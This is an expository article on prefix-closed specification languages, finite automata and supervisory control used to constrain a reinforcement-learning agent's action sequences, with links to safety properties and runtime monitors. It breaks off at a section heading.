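# Prefix-closed specification languages as constraints on the action sequences of a reinforcement-learning agent

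## How an agent's actions form strings and languages

A prefix-closed specification language is a set of action sequences that a designer allows a learning agent to produce. It is prefix-closed because whenever it contains a sequence, it also contains every initial part of that sequence. Designers use such sets when a rule concerns the order of actions rather than any single action or place. Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022) give two examples in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*. A robot in a warehouse with one-way traffic must not turn right twice in a row, because that makes a U-turn, and a scheduler of home appliances must not start the dryer before the washer. In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, Chen (2023) describes a wheeled robot whose faulty motor drive makes it more likely to break down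 after two right-turn commands in a row.

The approach takes its agent from reinforcement learning and uses formal language theory, the mathematics of strings of symbols, to express the rule.

### The learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step it picks an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Many tasks divide into episodes, which are runs that begin at a starting state and end when the agent reaches a goal.

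A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Neto (2010) explains in *Planning, Learning and Control Under Uncertainty Based on Discrete Event Systems* that a policy that looks only at the current state can do as well as one that also uses the history, because the past has no bearing on what comes next given the current state. With a rule about the order of actions, the agent can no longer rely on the current state alone.

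To find a good policy, the agent keeps a Q-value for every pair of state and action. The Q-value estimates the total future reward after taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. If each action in a state always leads to the same next state *s′*, the true Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation

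$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{b} Q^*(s',b),$$

where *R* is the reward and *b* ranges over the actions available in *s′*. The agent does not know the right-hand side in advance. Q-learning, one of the most popular algorithms in the field, turns the equation into a correction that the agent makes after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,R + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

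The term in brackets is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate in each update.

Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, every Q-value starts at 0, and the agent earns 10 for stepping into the goal and nothing for any other move. The first time it steps into the goal, the Q-value of that step rises from 0 to 0.5 × 10 = 5. The next time it arrives in the state just before the goal, the Q-value of the move that brought it there rises from 0 to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25. With repetition, the two Q-values approach their true values, 10 and 9, and the reward's effect on the Q-values spreads backwards from the goal one step at a time.

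The estimates do not always converge to the true values. In *Reinforcement Learning of Optimal Supervisor Based on Language Measure*, Yamasaki, Taniguchi and Ushio (2005) state the usual condition: Q-values converge to the true values with probability 1 if α shrinks at a suitable rate and the number of updates grows without limit. These updates must cover every entry, so the agent must keep trying every action in every state, which Chen calls persistent exploration. An action it never tries keeps its initial value, and the maximum in the update can then carry any error in that value to earlier states.

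Agents meet this requirement by keeping some randomness in their choices. Under an ε-greedy policy, for instance, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value but picks at random with a small probability ε. If every action has a positive probability in every state, so does every finite sequence of actions short of the goal, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. An agent that chooses uniformly among four moves performs any particular sequence of four with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. Such a sequence is rare within one episode but keeps recurring over endless episodes. A rule that removes actions makes some of these products zero, so constraining the agent's behaviour can also limit what it learns.

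### Actions as letters

Suppose an observer records only the agent's actions, not the states or rewards, and writes one letter for each action. In an example with two actions, *d* stands for a move down and *r* for a move right.

An alphabet is a nonempty finite set of symbols, in this case {*d*, *r*}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet. The string *drd* means that the agent went down, then right, then down. The agent's action string is the sequence of all its actions since the start of the episode. Before the first move, it is the empty string, written λ, which has length zero. Joining λ to another string leaves that string unchanged, so λ*dr* = *dr*λ = *dr*.

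A prefix of a string is an initial part of it, including the empty string λ and the whole string, so the prefixes of *drd* are λ, *d*, *dr* and *drd*. The string *rd* is a substring of *drd* but not a prefix, because it does not start at the beginning. An agent whose action string is now *drd* had the action strings λ, *d* and *dr* earlier in the same episode, but never *rd*.

A language, in this technical sense, is any set of strings over an alphabet. It needs no grammar and no meaning. The set {*dr*, *rd*} is a language with two members, and the set of all strings over {*d*, *r*} in which *r* never directly follows *r* is a language with infinitely many. The prefix closure of a language *L*, written with a bar, collects every prefix of every member:

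$$\overline{L} = \{\,u : u \text{ is a prefix of some } w \in L\,\}.$$

Since each string is a prefix of itself, the closure contains all of *L* and possibly other strings. For example, the closure of {*dr*, *rd*} is {λ, *d*, *r*, *dr*, *rd*}.

A language is prefix-closed if it equals its closure. The set {λ, *d*, *dr*} is prefix-closed, but {*dr*} is not, because it lacks λ and *d*. The infinite language of all strings without *rr* is also prefix-closed, because removing the end of a string cannot create an *rr*. The language of all strings that end in *d* is not prefix-closed, because it contains *rd* but not its prefix *r*.

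### The grid and its rule

Chen uses a task small enough to check by hand. The agent moves on a 4-by-4 grid whose cells are numbered 0 to 15, row by row. It starts in cell 0 at the top left, and its goal is cell 15 at the bottom right. Its four actions are up (*u*), right (*r*), down (*d*) and left (*l*). Each moves it one cell in that direction, or leaves it in place if the border blocks it. The agent must never move right twice in a row.

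The rule, as a language, is the set of action strings that do not contain *rr*. With four letters, it excludes one of the 16 strings of length two and seven of the 64 strings of length three. It excludes a much larger share of the shortest routes to the goal, which consist of three moves right and three moves down and can be arranged in 20 ways. The agent can still reach the goal in six moves, but only by the four routes without two right moves in a row: *rdrdrd*, *rdrddr*, *rddrdr* and *drdrdr*.

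The agent can reach cell 1, just to the right of the start, by many sequences of actions. Whether it may go right next depends on which sequence it took, so the rule has to refer to strings.

| Action string so far | Cells visited | May the agent take *r* next? |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 0, 1 | No |
| *ur* | 0, 0, 1 | No |
| *ru* | 0, 1, 1 | Yes |
| *dru* | 0, 4, 5, 1 | Yes |

The last row is Chen's own example. In the third row, the agent bumps into the top border and stays where it is, and it may then go right because the bump put a *u* between the two right moves. The letters record commands, not changes of position. This is appropriate for the robot with the faulty motor drive, because the danger lies in the commands.

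A table that lists the allowed moves for each cell can prevent *rr*, but it also excludes strings that the rule allows. Among the cells that the agent can reach, no two neighbours in the same row may both allow *r*, because the agent could then move right twice in succession. The last cell of a row may not allow *r* either, because the agent would bump into the border, stay put and be free to repeat the move. This leaves at most two cells in each row with a right move. If cell 0 allows *r*, cell 1 never can, so the agent cannot produce *drur*, even though the rule allows it.

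Chen calls the table's method static pruning. An action removed for a state is unavailable on every visit to that state. Under dynamic pruning, an action's availability depends on the action string that brought the agent to the state, so the same action can be unavailable on one visit and available on the next. This rule doesn't require storing the full string, only whether the last letter was *r*. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can store that information. A designer could also add the agent's last move to its state. When the rule is less obvious, the automaton provides a systematic way to work out what information to add.

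### Where the idea comes from

The practice of stating rules as languages comes from the control of discrete-event systems and predates its use with learning agents. Ramadge and Wonham's survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) describes these as systems that evolve through abrupt events at possibly irregular times, such as computer operating systems. Their earlier paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), treats such a process as the generator of a formal language and builds its controller, the supervisor, from a machine that recognises the desired language. A supervisor maps the string of events so far to the set of events that may come next. It can disable some events but not others, such as machine faults, and it cannot force an event to happen. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*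 (2026) still defines a supervisor as a function from finite action sequences to sets of admissible actions.

The original theory involves no learning. The designer supplies an exact model of the process and an exact specification. Yamasaki and colleagues objected that in practice the designer may not have either, so they let the supervisor learn. Their method assigns a Q-value to each pair of a state and a set of events to disable there, and it uses rewards instead of a written specification. They tested it in simulation on a standard puzzle in which two philosophers share two forks and get stuck if each holds one. The supervisor learned to disable the events that led to deadlock, and it ended up identical to the optimal supervisor under the original theory.

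In Neto's 2010 thesis, by contrast, the designer fixes the supervisor beforehand, and a controller uses Q-learning to find the best behaviour within the limits that the supervisor leaves. Neto proposes, among other uses, placing a robot in a new environment while ensuring, for safety, that it never tries certain sequences of actions. Apart from working in continuous time, Neto uses the same arrangement that Raman and colleagues, and Chen, later adopt.

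Raman and colleagues nevertheless describe their paper, "to the best of our information", as the first to bridge supervisory control theory and reinforcement learning. This is wrong. Yamasaki and colleagues had joined the two fields some sixteen years before, building on their own earlier work, which Neto traces to 2003. Neto's combination is even closer to what Raman and colleagues do. *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (2021) also came out before their paper. The oversight looks innocent, since none of this work is among the paper's nine references. Raman and colleagues can still claim novelty for combining automata for safe and unsafe action sequences with reward machines, which are automata that make the reward depend on the history of states. Reward machines did not exist when Neto wrote. Researchers in the two fields have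 generally been slow to notice each other's work, and *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for State Avoidance in Discrete Event Systems* (2025) still calls the fields' convergence "in its nascent stages".

The term "specification language" also comes from earlier work. *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2017) uses the phrase "prefix-closed and non-empty specification language" in its conditions for the existence of a supervisor. Chen applies the term to the exploring agent and defines a specification language as a set of action strings, taken from those the agent could produce without any rule, that is both regular, which means that some finite automaton recognises it, and prefix-closed. The set of strings without *rr* meets both conditions.

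## Why the allowed behaviour must contain every prefix of its strings

A supervised agent produces its string one action at a time and passes through every prefix on the way, so the strings it can produce always form a prefix-closed set. A designer can write a rule as any set of action strings, but the agent cannot produce exactly that set unless it is prefix-closed. Conversely, for almost any prefix-closed set, some supervisor makes the agent produce exactly that set.

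### Every supervised agent produces a prefix-closed set

Write Π(*w*) for the set of actions that a supervisor Π allows after the action string *w*. Let *L*(*G*) be the set of action strings that the agent could produce with no rule at all, where *G* is the environment automaton, which consists of the task's states and the moves between them. Chen defines *L*(Π/*G*), the set of strings the agent can produce under the supervisor, by recursion. The empty string λ belongs to it, and for any string *w* and action *a*,

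$$wa \in L(\Pi/G) \iff w \in L(\Pi/G),\quad wa \in L(G)\quad\text{and}\quad a \in \Pi(w).$$

A nonempty string can enter the set only as a one-action extension of a string already there. If *drd* is in the set, then so is *dr*, and therefore *d*. This property, called prefix closure, holds however the supervisor makes its choices. Chen counts even a mechanism that disables actions at random as a supervisor. If a designer's set *K* contains a string but lacks one of its prefixes, no supervisor can make the agent produce exactly the strings in *K*.

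*L*(Π/*G*) includes what the agent has done partway through an episode, so it is prefix-closed even though the set of complete routes to the goal of the grid is not (*rdrdrd* is a route, but *rdr* is not). A robot whose battery dies after *rdr* has still done *rdr*, and a rule about its behaviour must either allow or forbid that string. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) makes the same point about computer programs. A monitor must prohibit a partial execution that violates the policy, even if some continuation would satisfy it, because the program might stop before it gets that far.

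### A supervisor for any prefix-closed set

Chen's Lemma 5.1 gives the converse. Let *L* be a prefix-closed set of strings, all of them in *L*(*G*). The supervisor that does the job allows exactly those actions that keep the string inside *L*:

$$\Pi(w) = \{\,a : wa \in L\,\}.$$

Under the rule against two right moves in a row, Π(λ) contains all four moves, Π(*dr*) contains only *u*, *d* and *l*, and Π(*dru*) contains all four again.

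The proof that the agent then produces exactly *L* is by induction on string length. Both *L* and *L*(Π/*G*) contain λ, so they agree on strings of length zero. Suppose they agree on all strings of length *n*, and take a string *wa* of length *n* + 1.

If *wa* is in *L*, then *w* is in *L* because *L* is prefix-closed, so the agent can produce *w* by the induction hypothesis. The action *a* is in Π(*w*) by the definition of Π, and *wa* is in *L*(*G*) because *L* is a subset of *L*(*G*). The agent can therefore produce *wa*.

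Conversely, if the agent can produce *wa*, then *a* is in Π(*w*), so *wa* is in *L* by the definition of Π. The two sets therefore agree on strings of length *n* + 1 and, by induction, on strings of every length.

The proof uses the prefix closure of *L* only once, to show that the agent can reach *w*. The second half of the proof works for any set. If a designer applies the same formula to a set that contains λ but is not prefix-closed, the agent still never leaves the set, but it cannot reach members that have a prefix outside the set.

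The lemma also assumes that the supervisor can disable every action, since Π(*w*) may omit any of them, and that it sees every action the agent takes. Events the supervisor cannot disable, such as machine faults, require a further condition.

A less obvious assumption is that *L* contains λ. Chen calls the base case trivial because λ belongs to both languages by definition, but the empty set is also prefix-closed and does not contain λ. An agent that has not yet moved has already produced λ, so no supervisor can enforce a rule that forbids it. The lemma therefore needs *L* to be nonempty, which is enough because every nonempty prefix-closed set contains λ. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), note the same exception for monitors of computer programs. Earlier work had assumed that the empty execution obeys every rule. They show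 that this assumption is necessary, because no monitor can enforce a rule that every execution breaks.

The proof does not use regularity, the other condition in Chen's definition of a specification language. Regularity matters because it lets the supervisor work with a finite memory. For example, the rule that at no point may the agent have moved left more often than right is prefix-closed, and the formula for Π applies to it without change. But the agent can bump into the right-hand border any number of times, so the supervisor has to keep a count with no upper limit, which no finite automaton can do. Schneider gives a similar example from programming, a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its own past values, but adds that the security policies of real systems seem to need only modest storage.

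### A rule that is not prefix-closed

Suppose a robot has two actions, *open* and *close*, that work a valve, and the designer wants every *open* to be followed at once by *close*. The natural way to write this as a language is

$$K = (open\ close)^*,$$

where the star means any number of repetitions, including none. *K* is regular and contains λ, but it does not contain the string *open*. The robot cannot produce *open close* without first having produced *open*, so no supervisor can make it produce exactly *K*.

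The designer can replace *K* with a larger prefix-closed set or a smaller one. The smallest prefix-closed set that contains *K* is its prefix closure, which adds the strings that end in *open*, such as *open* and *open close open*. The supervisor for this closure allows *open*, then only *close*, then only *open* again. The largest prefix-closed set inside *K* is {λ}. Every other member of *K* begins with *open*, so a prefix-closed set that included one would also have to include the string *open*, which *K* lacks. The supervisor for {λ} disables both actions from the start, so the robot obeys the rule but is useless because it never moves.

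Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2017) note in *On the Relation between Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control of Non-Terminating Processes* that any union and any intersection of prefix-closed languages is again prefix-closed. Every language therefore has a largest prefix-closed subset, which is the union of all its prefix-closed subsets, and a smallest prefix-closed superset, which is the intersection of all the prefix-closed languages that contain it. The two can differ greatly, as they do for some rules for the grid.

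| Rule | Prefix closure | Largest prefix-closed subset |
|---|---|---|
| No *rr* | The same set | The same set |
| Every *open* followed at once by *close* | Also allows strings that end in *open* | λ only |
| An even number of right moves | All strings | Strings with no right move |
| The last action is *d* | All strings | The empty set |

If the rule requires an even number of right moves, its prefix closure does not constrain the agent, because one more *r* can always make an odd count even. The largest prefix-closed subset confines the agent to the left-hand column of the grid, since the first right move would make the count odd. If the rule requires the last action to be *d*, the empty string λ breaks it, so the largest prefix-closed subset is empty and has no supervisor.

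Two similar conditions in the supervisor's formula can produce different languages. If the condition is *wa* ∈ *K*, and *K* contains λ, the agent produces the largest prefix-closed subset of *K*. If *wa* only has to be in the closure of *K*, the agent produces the whole closure. Chen uses the closure in the formula, which makes no difference for the prefix-closed languages that the lemma covers. But a designer who applied the formula to a rule that is not prefix-closed would get the closure, which is looser than the rule, without any warning.

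Which version to use depends on how bad an unfinished string is. If the valve must never be open when the robot loses power, the designer has to use the smaller set, even though it rules out opening the valve at all. Schneider observes that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the original policy, but forbids some executions that the original allows. If a valve left open does little harm, the closure is the better choice, because it keeps everything the designer wanted to permit. If the hardware can open and close the valve in a single command, the designer can sometimes avoid the choice by making that command one letter of the alphabet. The language then consists of all repetitions of that letter, which is prefix-closed, but the hardware has to make sure that nothing interrupts the command halfway.

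### Bad prefixes and safety properties

When a language *L* is prefix-closed, an agent that breaks the rule cannot repair the violation later. If *w* is outside *L*, so is every extension of *w*, since otherwise *w* would be a prefix of a member and would have to belong to *L*. A bad prefix is a string that breaks the rule and that no later actions can repair. The string *drru* breaks the rule against *rr*, and its shortest bad prefix is *drr*, so the supervisor has to disable *r* after *dr*. With *K*, the string *open* breaks the rule but is not a bad prefix, because a later *close* repairs it. The strings *close* and *open open* are bad prefixes.

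Researchers who prove computer programs correct have long used the same idea under another name. In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which stipulate that some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs, from liveness properties, which stipulate that some "good thing" does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned both descriptions into formal definitions. They model an execution σ as an infinite sequence of program states, in which a program that has finished repeats its last state for ever. A property *P* is a set of such sequences. If σ*ᵢ* stands for the first *i* states of σ, then *P* is a safety property if and only if

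$$\text{for every } \sigma \notin P \text{ there is an } i \text{ such that } \sigma_i\beta \notin P \text{ for every infinite sequence } \beta.$$

A violation of a safety property must happen at an identifiable point, after which nothing can remedy it. For example, first-come-first-served is violated when a request is served while an earlier one is still waiting. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2019) describes a safety language as one in which every excluded infinite word has a bad prefix.

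The definition is simpler for programs whose executions always end, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) consider in *Edit Automata*. If such a program can perform its actions in any order, a rule is a safety property when every extension of a violating sequence also violates the rule. This is the same condition as prefix closure, stated for the strings outside the language instead of those inside it.

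Whether the open/close rule is a safety property depends on whether runs can stop. If runs never end, it is one, because any infinite sequence that breaks the alternation contains a misplaced *open* or *close*, and the string up to and including that action is a bad prefix. A violation with no bad prefix is possible only when a run can stop just after *open*.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They define a liveness property as one that every finite sequence can be extended to satisfy. *K* splits in the same way. Its safety part is its prefix closure, and its liveness part can be the set of strings that do not end in *open*, since adding a *close* puts any string into that set. A supervisor can enforce the safety part exactly, but it cannot enforce the liveness part, because it can only disable actions and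 the liveness part requires something to happen eventually.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break the policy. The monitor can use only the steps so far, not future steps or other possible executions. Whether an execution breaks the policy must therefore depend on that execution alone. If a finite execution breaks the policy, every extension of it must too, and any execution that breaks the policy must do so after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

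Whether an execution satisfies a policy must depend on that execution alone, which also limits what a designer can write as a set of action strings. For example, no specification language can express the rule that the agent should start with a right move in half of its episodes, because that rule does not forbid any particular string.

The converse does not hold, because there are safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. Every violation has a bad prefix, the execution up to the point where the wait becomes too long. But time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. Chen's lemma avoids the problem by assuming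 that the supervisor can block every action, which rules out treating the passage of time as an action.

A learning agent's supervisor removes the forbidden action and lets the agent choose another, whereas some monitors halt the program. Schneider finds that letting a monitored program substitute a different step does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. Removing the monitor's power to halt would shrink that set, because under some policies an execution can reach a point where no next step is acceptable. A learning agent can similarly reach a dead end, a point short of the goal where the supervisor disables every action. Chen notes that the episode then ends early and that the agent's behaviour up to that point still meets the specification.

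### Monitors that insert or suppress actions

A monitor can do more than halt a program. Ligatti and colleagues compare four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, a suppression automaton can also drop single actions, and an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do all of these.

Whether the extra powers help depends on what counts as enforcement. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement precise if the output always obeys the rule and, whenever the program's own run is valid, the monitor passes on each action before processing the next. For programs that can perform their actions in any order, every kind of monitor they test against this standard precisely enforces all safety properties and only those. Under the open/close rule, for example, the monitor has to pass on *open* at once, because the program may be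 about to issue *close*, which would make the run valid. If the program stops instead, the monitor has let a violation through. Adding its own *close* straight away would not help, because that would interfere with valid runs in which the program closes the valve itself.

Without the requirement to keep in step, edit automata can enforce more. Ligatti and colleagues (2005) describe a monitor that holds back the program's actions while letting the program run as if they had been carried out. The monitor releases the whole held sequence once it is valid. For a single valve, it withholds *open* until *close* arrives and then lets both through. If *close* never arrives, the valve never opens. This monitor enforces *K* exactly, which no supervisor that only disables actions can do.

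The technique works for a class that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, provided that the empty execution is valid and the monitor can compute whether a finite sequence is valid. In such a property, an infinite run is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid prefixes. The class contains all the safety properties and some others, but not every rule that resembles *K*. For example, a program can open two valves and then close and reopen them one at a time, alternating for ever. It closes each valve after every opening, but once it has opened the first, the two are never closed at the same time, so the monitor would wait for ever for a valid sequence to release.

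Edit automata therefore refute the general claim that monitors can enforce only safety properties, but they are of less help with a learning agent. After each action, a Q-learning agent needs the reward and the next state to update its estimates and choose its next action. An action that the monitor holds back produces neither, so the monitor would have to invent them, and it would need a model of the environment to do that well. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit with the example of email. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide whether to send the message. Their *Edit Automata* recommends the stricter standard, in which the monitor keeps in step with the program, for interactive programs that need a value back from each action before they can continue. A reinforcement-learning agent needs the same kind of feedback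 from its environment.

A monitor can also enforce more than safety properties if the designer knows that the program cannot produce certain sequences. Ligatti and colleagues describe a system in which every program closes its open resources before it exits, because someone has inserted instructions to close them at every exit point. Even a monitor that can only halt programs can then safely allow an *open*, since a *close* is sure to follow. The designer of the valve robot can arrange something similar. Under the supervisor for the prefix closure, *close* is the only action available after *open*, so the robot leaves the valve open only if the episode ends between the two. A time limit could end it there, but the designer can make the limit take effect only when the valve is closed. A power failure could also end it there, and no choice of language can prevent that.

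## How a finite automaton generates the allowed strings

A finite automaton reads the agent's actions one letter at a time, and its current state holds all the information about past actions needed to apply the rule. A supervisor using the automaton therefore does not have to store the whole action string.

### Generated and marked languages

Chen defines a deterministic automaton by a finite set of states, an alphabet, a transition function δ, an initial state *s*₀ and a set *M* of marked states. The value δ(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows *s* when the automaton reads the letter *a*. Some pairs of state and letter may have no value, in which case the automaton cannot read that letter in that state. No pair has more than one value, so a string leads to at most one state. If δ(*s*₀, *w*) stands for the state that the automaton reaches after reading all of *w*, an automaton *H* has two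 languages:

$$L(H) = \{\,w : \delta(s_0,w) \text{ exists}\,\}, \qquad L_m(H) = \{\,w \in L(H) : \delta(s_0,w) \in M\,\}.$$

The language *L*(*H*) that *H* generates contains every string *H* can read. The language *L*ₘ(*H*) that *H* marks contains only the strings that take *H* to a marked state.

An automaton for the valve robot has two states, *shut* and *ajar*. It starts in *shut*, the only marked state. The letter *open* takes it from *shut* to *ajar*, and *close* takes it back. It marks the set *K* of completed open/close pairs but generates the prefix closure of *K*. Chen states that if an automaton can reach every state and can get from every state to a marked one, the language it generates is the prefix closure of the language it marks.

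A generated language is always prefix-closed, because the automaton has to read every prefix of a string before it can read the whole. If all states are marked, the marked language is the same as the generated language, so it is also prefix-closed. Čevorová, Jirásková and colleagues note in *Operations on Automata with All States Final* (2014) that the converse holds for the smallest automaton, which has no superfluous states. Its marked language is prefix-closed only if every state is marked. The valve automaton's marked language is not prefix-closed, because *ajar* is unmarked. Čevorová and colleagues add that an automaton with every state marked and no transition missing accepts every string. A specification automaton with every state marked therefore excludes strings only through its missing transitions.

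A designer can also test whether a larger automaton's language is prefix-closed without shrinking the automaton first. In *On NFAs Where All States are Final, Initial, or Both*, Kao, Rampersad and Shallit (2008) mark every state from which the automaton can reach a marked state, which gives the prefix closure, and then check whether the new automaton accepts any string that the old one rejects. This takes polynomial time for a deterministic automaton. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for a nondeterministic automaton, in which one letter may lead to several states, so no efficient method is known for that case. Converting a nondeterministic automaton to a deterministic one can turn *n* states into 2ⁿ, even when all its states are marked.

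### Building the automaton for the running rule

The rule against two right moves in a row needs two states, both marked. The automaton starts in state 0.

| State | *u* | *d* | *l* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the last action was not *r*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (the last action was *r*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

On the string *drur*, the automaton passes through states 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. On *drr*, it reaches state 1 after *dr* and cannot read the second *r*.

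The language determines the states of the smallest automaton. *Quotient Complexity of Closed Languages* (Brzozowski, Jirásková and Zou, 2009) uses quotients, where the quotient of *L* by a string *w* is the set of all continuations *x* for which *wx* is in *L*. Two strings can share a state exactly when they have the same quotient, because the rule then allows the same continuations after both. Under the running rule, an allowed string that does not end in *r* can be followed by any member of *L*, while one that ends in *r* can be followed only by members that do not begin with *r*. A forbidden string has no allowed continuation, so its quotient is empty. Since there are two nonempty quotients, the automaton needs at least two states.

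Designers can use the same method to decide what information to add to the agent's own state. They have to distinguish two histories only if some continuation is allowed after one and forbidden after the other.

### Adding a violation state

Raman and colleagues use a second form of the automaton, in which every action has a transition in every state. They start from an automaton that generates the safe strings and change it in four steps:

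1. Add one new state, *s*ₐ, and make it the only marked state.
2. Keep every existing transition.
3. Wherever a state has no transition for some action, add one that leads to *s*ₐ.
4. Make every action in *s*ₐ lead back to *s*ₐ.

For the running rule, this adds a third state. The action *r* now leads from state 1 to *s*ₐ, and the automaton stays there whatever the agent does next. On *drru* it passes through 0, 0, 1, *s*ₐ and *s*ₐ. The supervisor makes the same decisions with either form. It disables *r* in state 1 because that transition is missing in the first form and leads to *s*ₐ in the second. The second form can also read the actions of an agent that no one is blocking, and it ends in *s*ₐ exactly when the agent has broken the rule.

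A marked state in Chen's automaton means that the string so far is allowed, whereas in Raman and colleagues' automaton it means a violation. Raman and colleagues point out that marked states in supervisory control theory are usually desirable, such as the end of a task. Anyone who moves an automaton from one tool to another has to check which meaning applies.

With the new marks, the automaton marks the complement of the specification language, which here is the set of strings that contain *rr*. This set contains every extension of each of its members, and Brzozowski and colleagues call such a set a right ideal.

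### Translating a rule into an automaton

Chen recommends stating the desired behaviour in ordinary language and then encoding its logic in the transitions of *H*. Mistakes can enter at either stage, and an example of Chen's own does not quite achieve its aim. The aim is to keep the agent from oscillating between two adjacent cells away from the border of a grid. The rule forbids *ud* (up, then down) and *rl* (right, then left) as substrings. Its automaton has three states:

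| State | *u* | *r* | *d* | *l* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start, or the last action was *d* or *l*) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (the last action was *u*) | 1 | 2 | none | 0 |
| 2 (the last action was *r*) | 1 | 2 | 0 | none |

The rule prevents long oscillations between up and down, because any three alternating moves contain *ud*. But it allows *du*, which takes the agent down one cell and back, and the supervisor doesn't block a move until the next *d*. The agent can therefore make one round trip if it begins with *d*, but none if it begins with *u*. Likewise, the rule allows *lr* but forbids *rl*. If the designer also forbids *du* and *lr*, the agent can't make these round trips, and the automaton needs five states, one for the start and one for each possible last action.

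The rule works less well near the border, because a bump adds a letter to the string without moving the agent. In the left-hand column, the agent can repeat *dul* for ever, moving down, moving up and bumping into the border, without the string ever containing *ud*. It can also get round the five-state version by repeating *dlul*. The rule also blocks harmless moves. If the agent bumps into the top border with *u*, it may not go down next, even though it has not moved. This does not contradict Chen's stated aim, which leaves out border cells, but 12 of the 16 cells in the 4-by-4 grid lie on the border.

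A rule about positions needs an automaton built from the map. Lima's course slides, *Discrete Event Dynamic Systems* (2002), give the standard method for handling illegal states. The designer deletes them and their transitions from the environment automaton *G*, then keeps the part that is still reachable. To forbid cell 5 of the grid, the designer deletes it and keeps the other 15. The slides also list state splitting, which replaces a state with several copies when the actions allowed there depend on how the agent arrived. To stop every immediate return to the previous cell, the designer can split each cell according to the neighbour from which the agent last entered it, and have bumps leave the state unchanged. The resulting automaton enforces the intended rule, but only on this map. It has at most 49 states, one for each of the 48 ordered pairs of neighbouring cells in the 4-by-4 grid,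 plus the start.

#### Forbidden substrings

When a rule forbids certain substrings, each state of *H* stands for the longest ending of the current string that could begin a forbidden substring. A single forbidden substring of length *k* therefore needs *k* states, which for *rdr* are λ, *r* and *rd*. If the automaton reads another *r* in state *r*, it stays there, because the second *r* may be the start of *rdr*.

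Raman and colleagues give a simpler recipe for this case, but it contains an error. They start with an automaton that marks the unsafe strings and send every missing transition back to the initial state. This works when only *rr* is forbidden, but their own example forbids both *ll* and *rr*. Suppose the designer draws the obvious automaton, with one path for *ll* and another for *rr*. On the string *lrr*, the first letter leads to the state for "one left turn". That state has no transition for *r*, so the recipe adds one back to the initial state. The last *r* then leads only to the state for "one right turn", and the automaton doesn't mark the string as unsafe. The paper lists *lrr* as unsafe, along with *rlrll*, which the automaton also misses. The transition for *r* should go from "one left turn" to "one right turn".

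#### Order and number

"*b* only after *a*" can mean at least three things. Each of the three versions below needs an automaton with only two states. If *b* may come only immediately after *a*, the states record whether the last action was *a*. Chen uses this version for a rule that the agent may move right only directly after moving down. If *b* may come at any time once *a* has happened, the first *a* moves the automaton to the second state, where it stays. A household that runs the washer once may then run the dryer as often as it likes. If each dryer run needs a washer run since the previous dryer run, *b* returns the automaton to the first state. The three automata allow different strings, so the designer has to decide which meaning the English sentence has.

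A rule that the agent may take an action at most *k* times needs a chain of *k* + 1 states. Each occurrence of the action moves the automaton to the next state, and the last state has no transition for it. If the limit applies only to consecutive occurrences, any other action returns the automaton to the first state. The running rule is the case *k* = 1.

The formal statement of a counting rule can also be wrong. Raman and colleagues require a robot to deliver an item within five steps of picking it up. Their formal condition allows at most five actions between the pick-up *p* and the drop *d* in any substring that begins with *p* and ends with *d*. A robot that picks up an item and never drops it produces no such substring, so it satisfies the condition. After a sixth step, the supervisor would disable *d* permanently, and the robot would have to keep the item. An automaton for the intended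 rule has seven states, one for a robot with empty hands and six for the number of steps since the pick-up, from zero to five. In the five-step state, *d* is the only action with a transition.

#### Temporal logic

Designers can also write the rule as a formula and let software build the automaton. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always" (□) and "next" (○) to ordinary logic. In this notation the running rule is

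$$\Box\,(r \rightarrow \bigcirc \neg r),$$

which says that whenever the agent moves right, its next action is not a right move. Lacerda (2013) starts from a safety specification in this logic, written over both the events and the states of a system, and derives a supervisor from it. Software of this kind removes slips such as the misdirected transition for *lrr*. It cannot correct a formula that does not express the designer's aim, such as one that forbids *ud* but forgets *du*.

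### How many strings a rule allows

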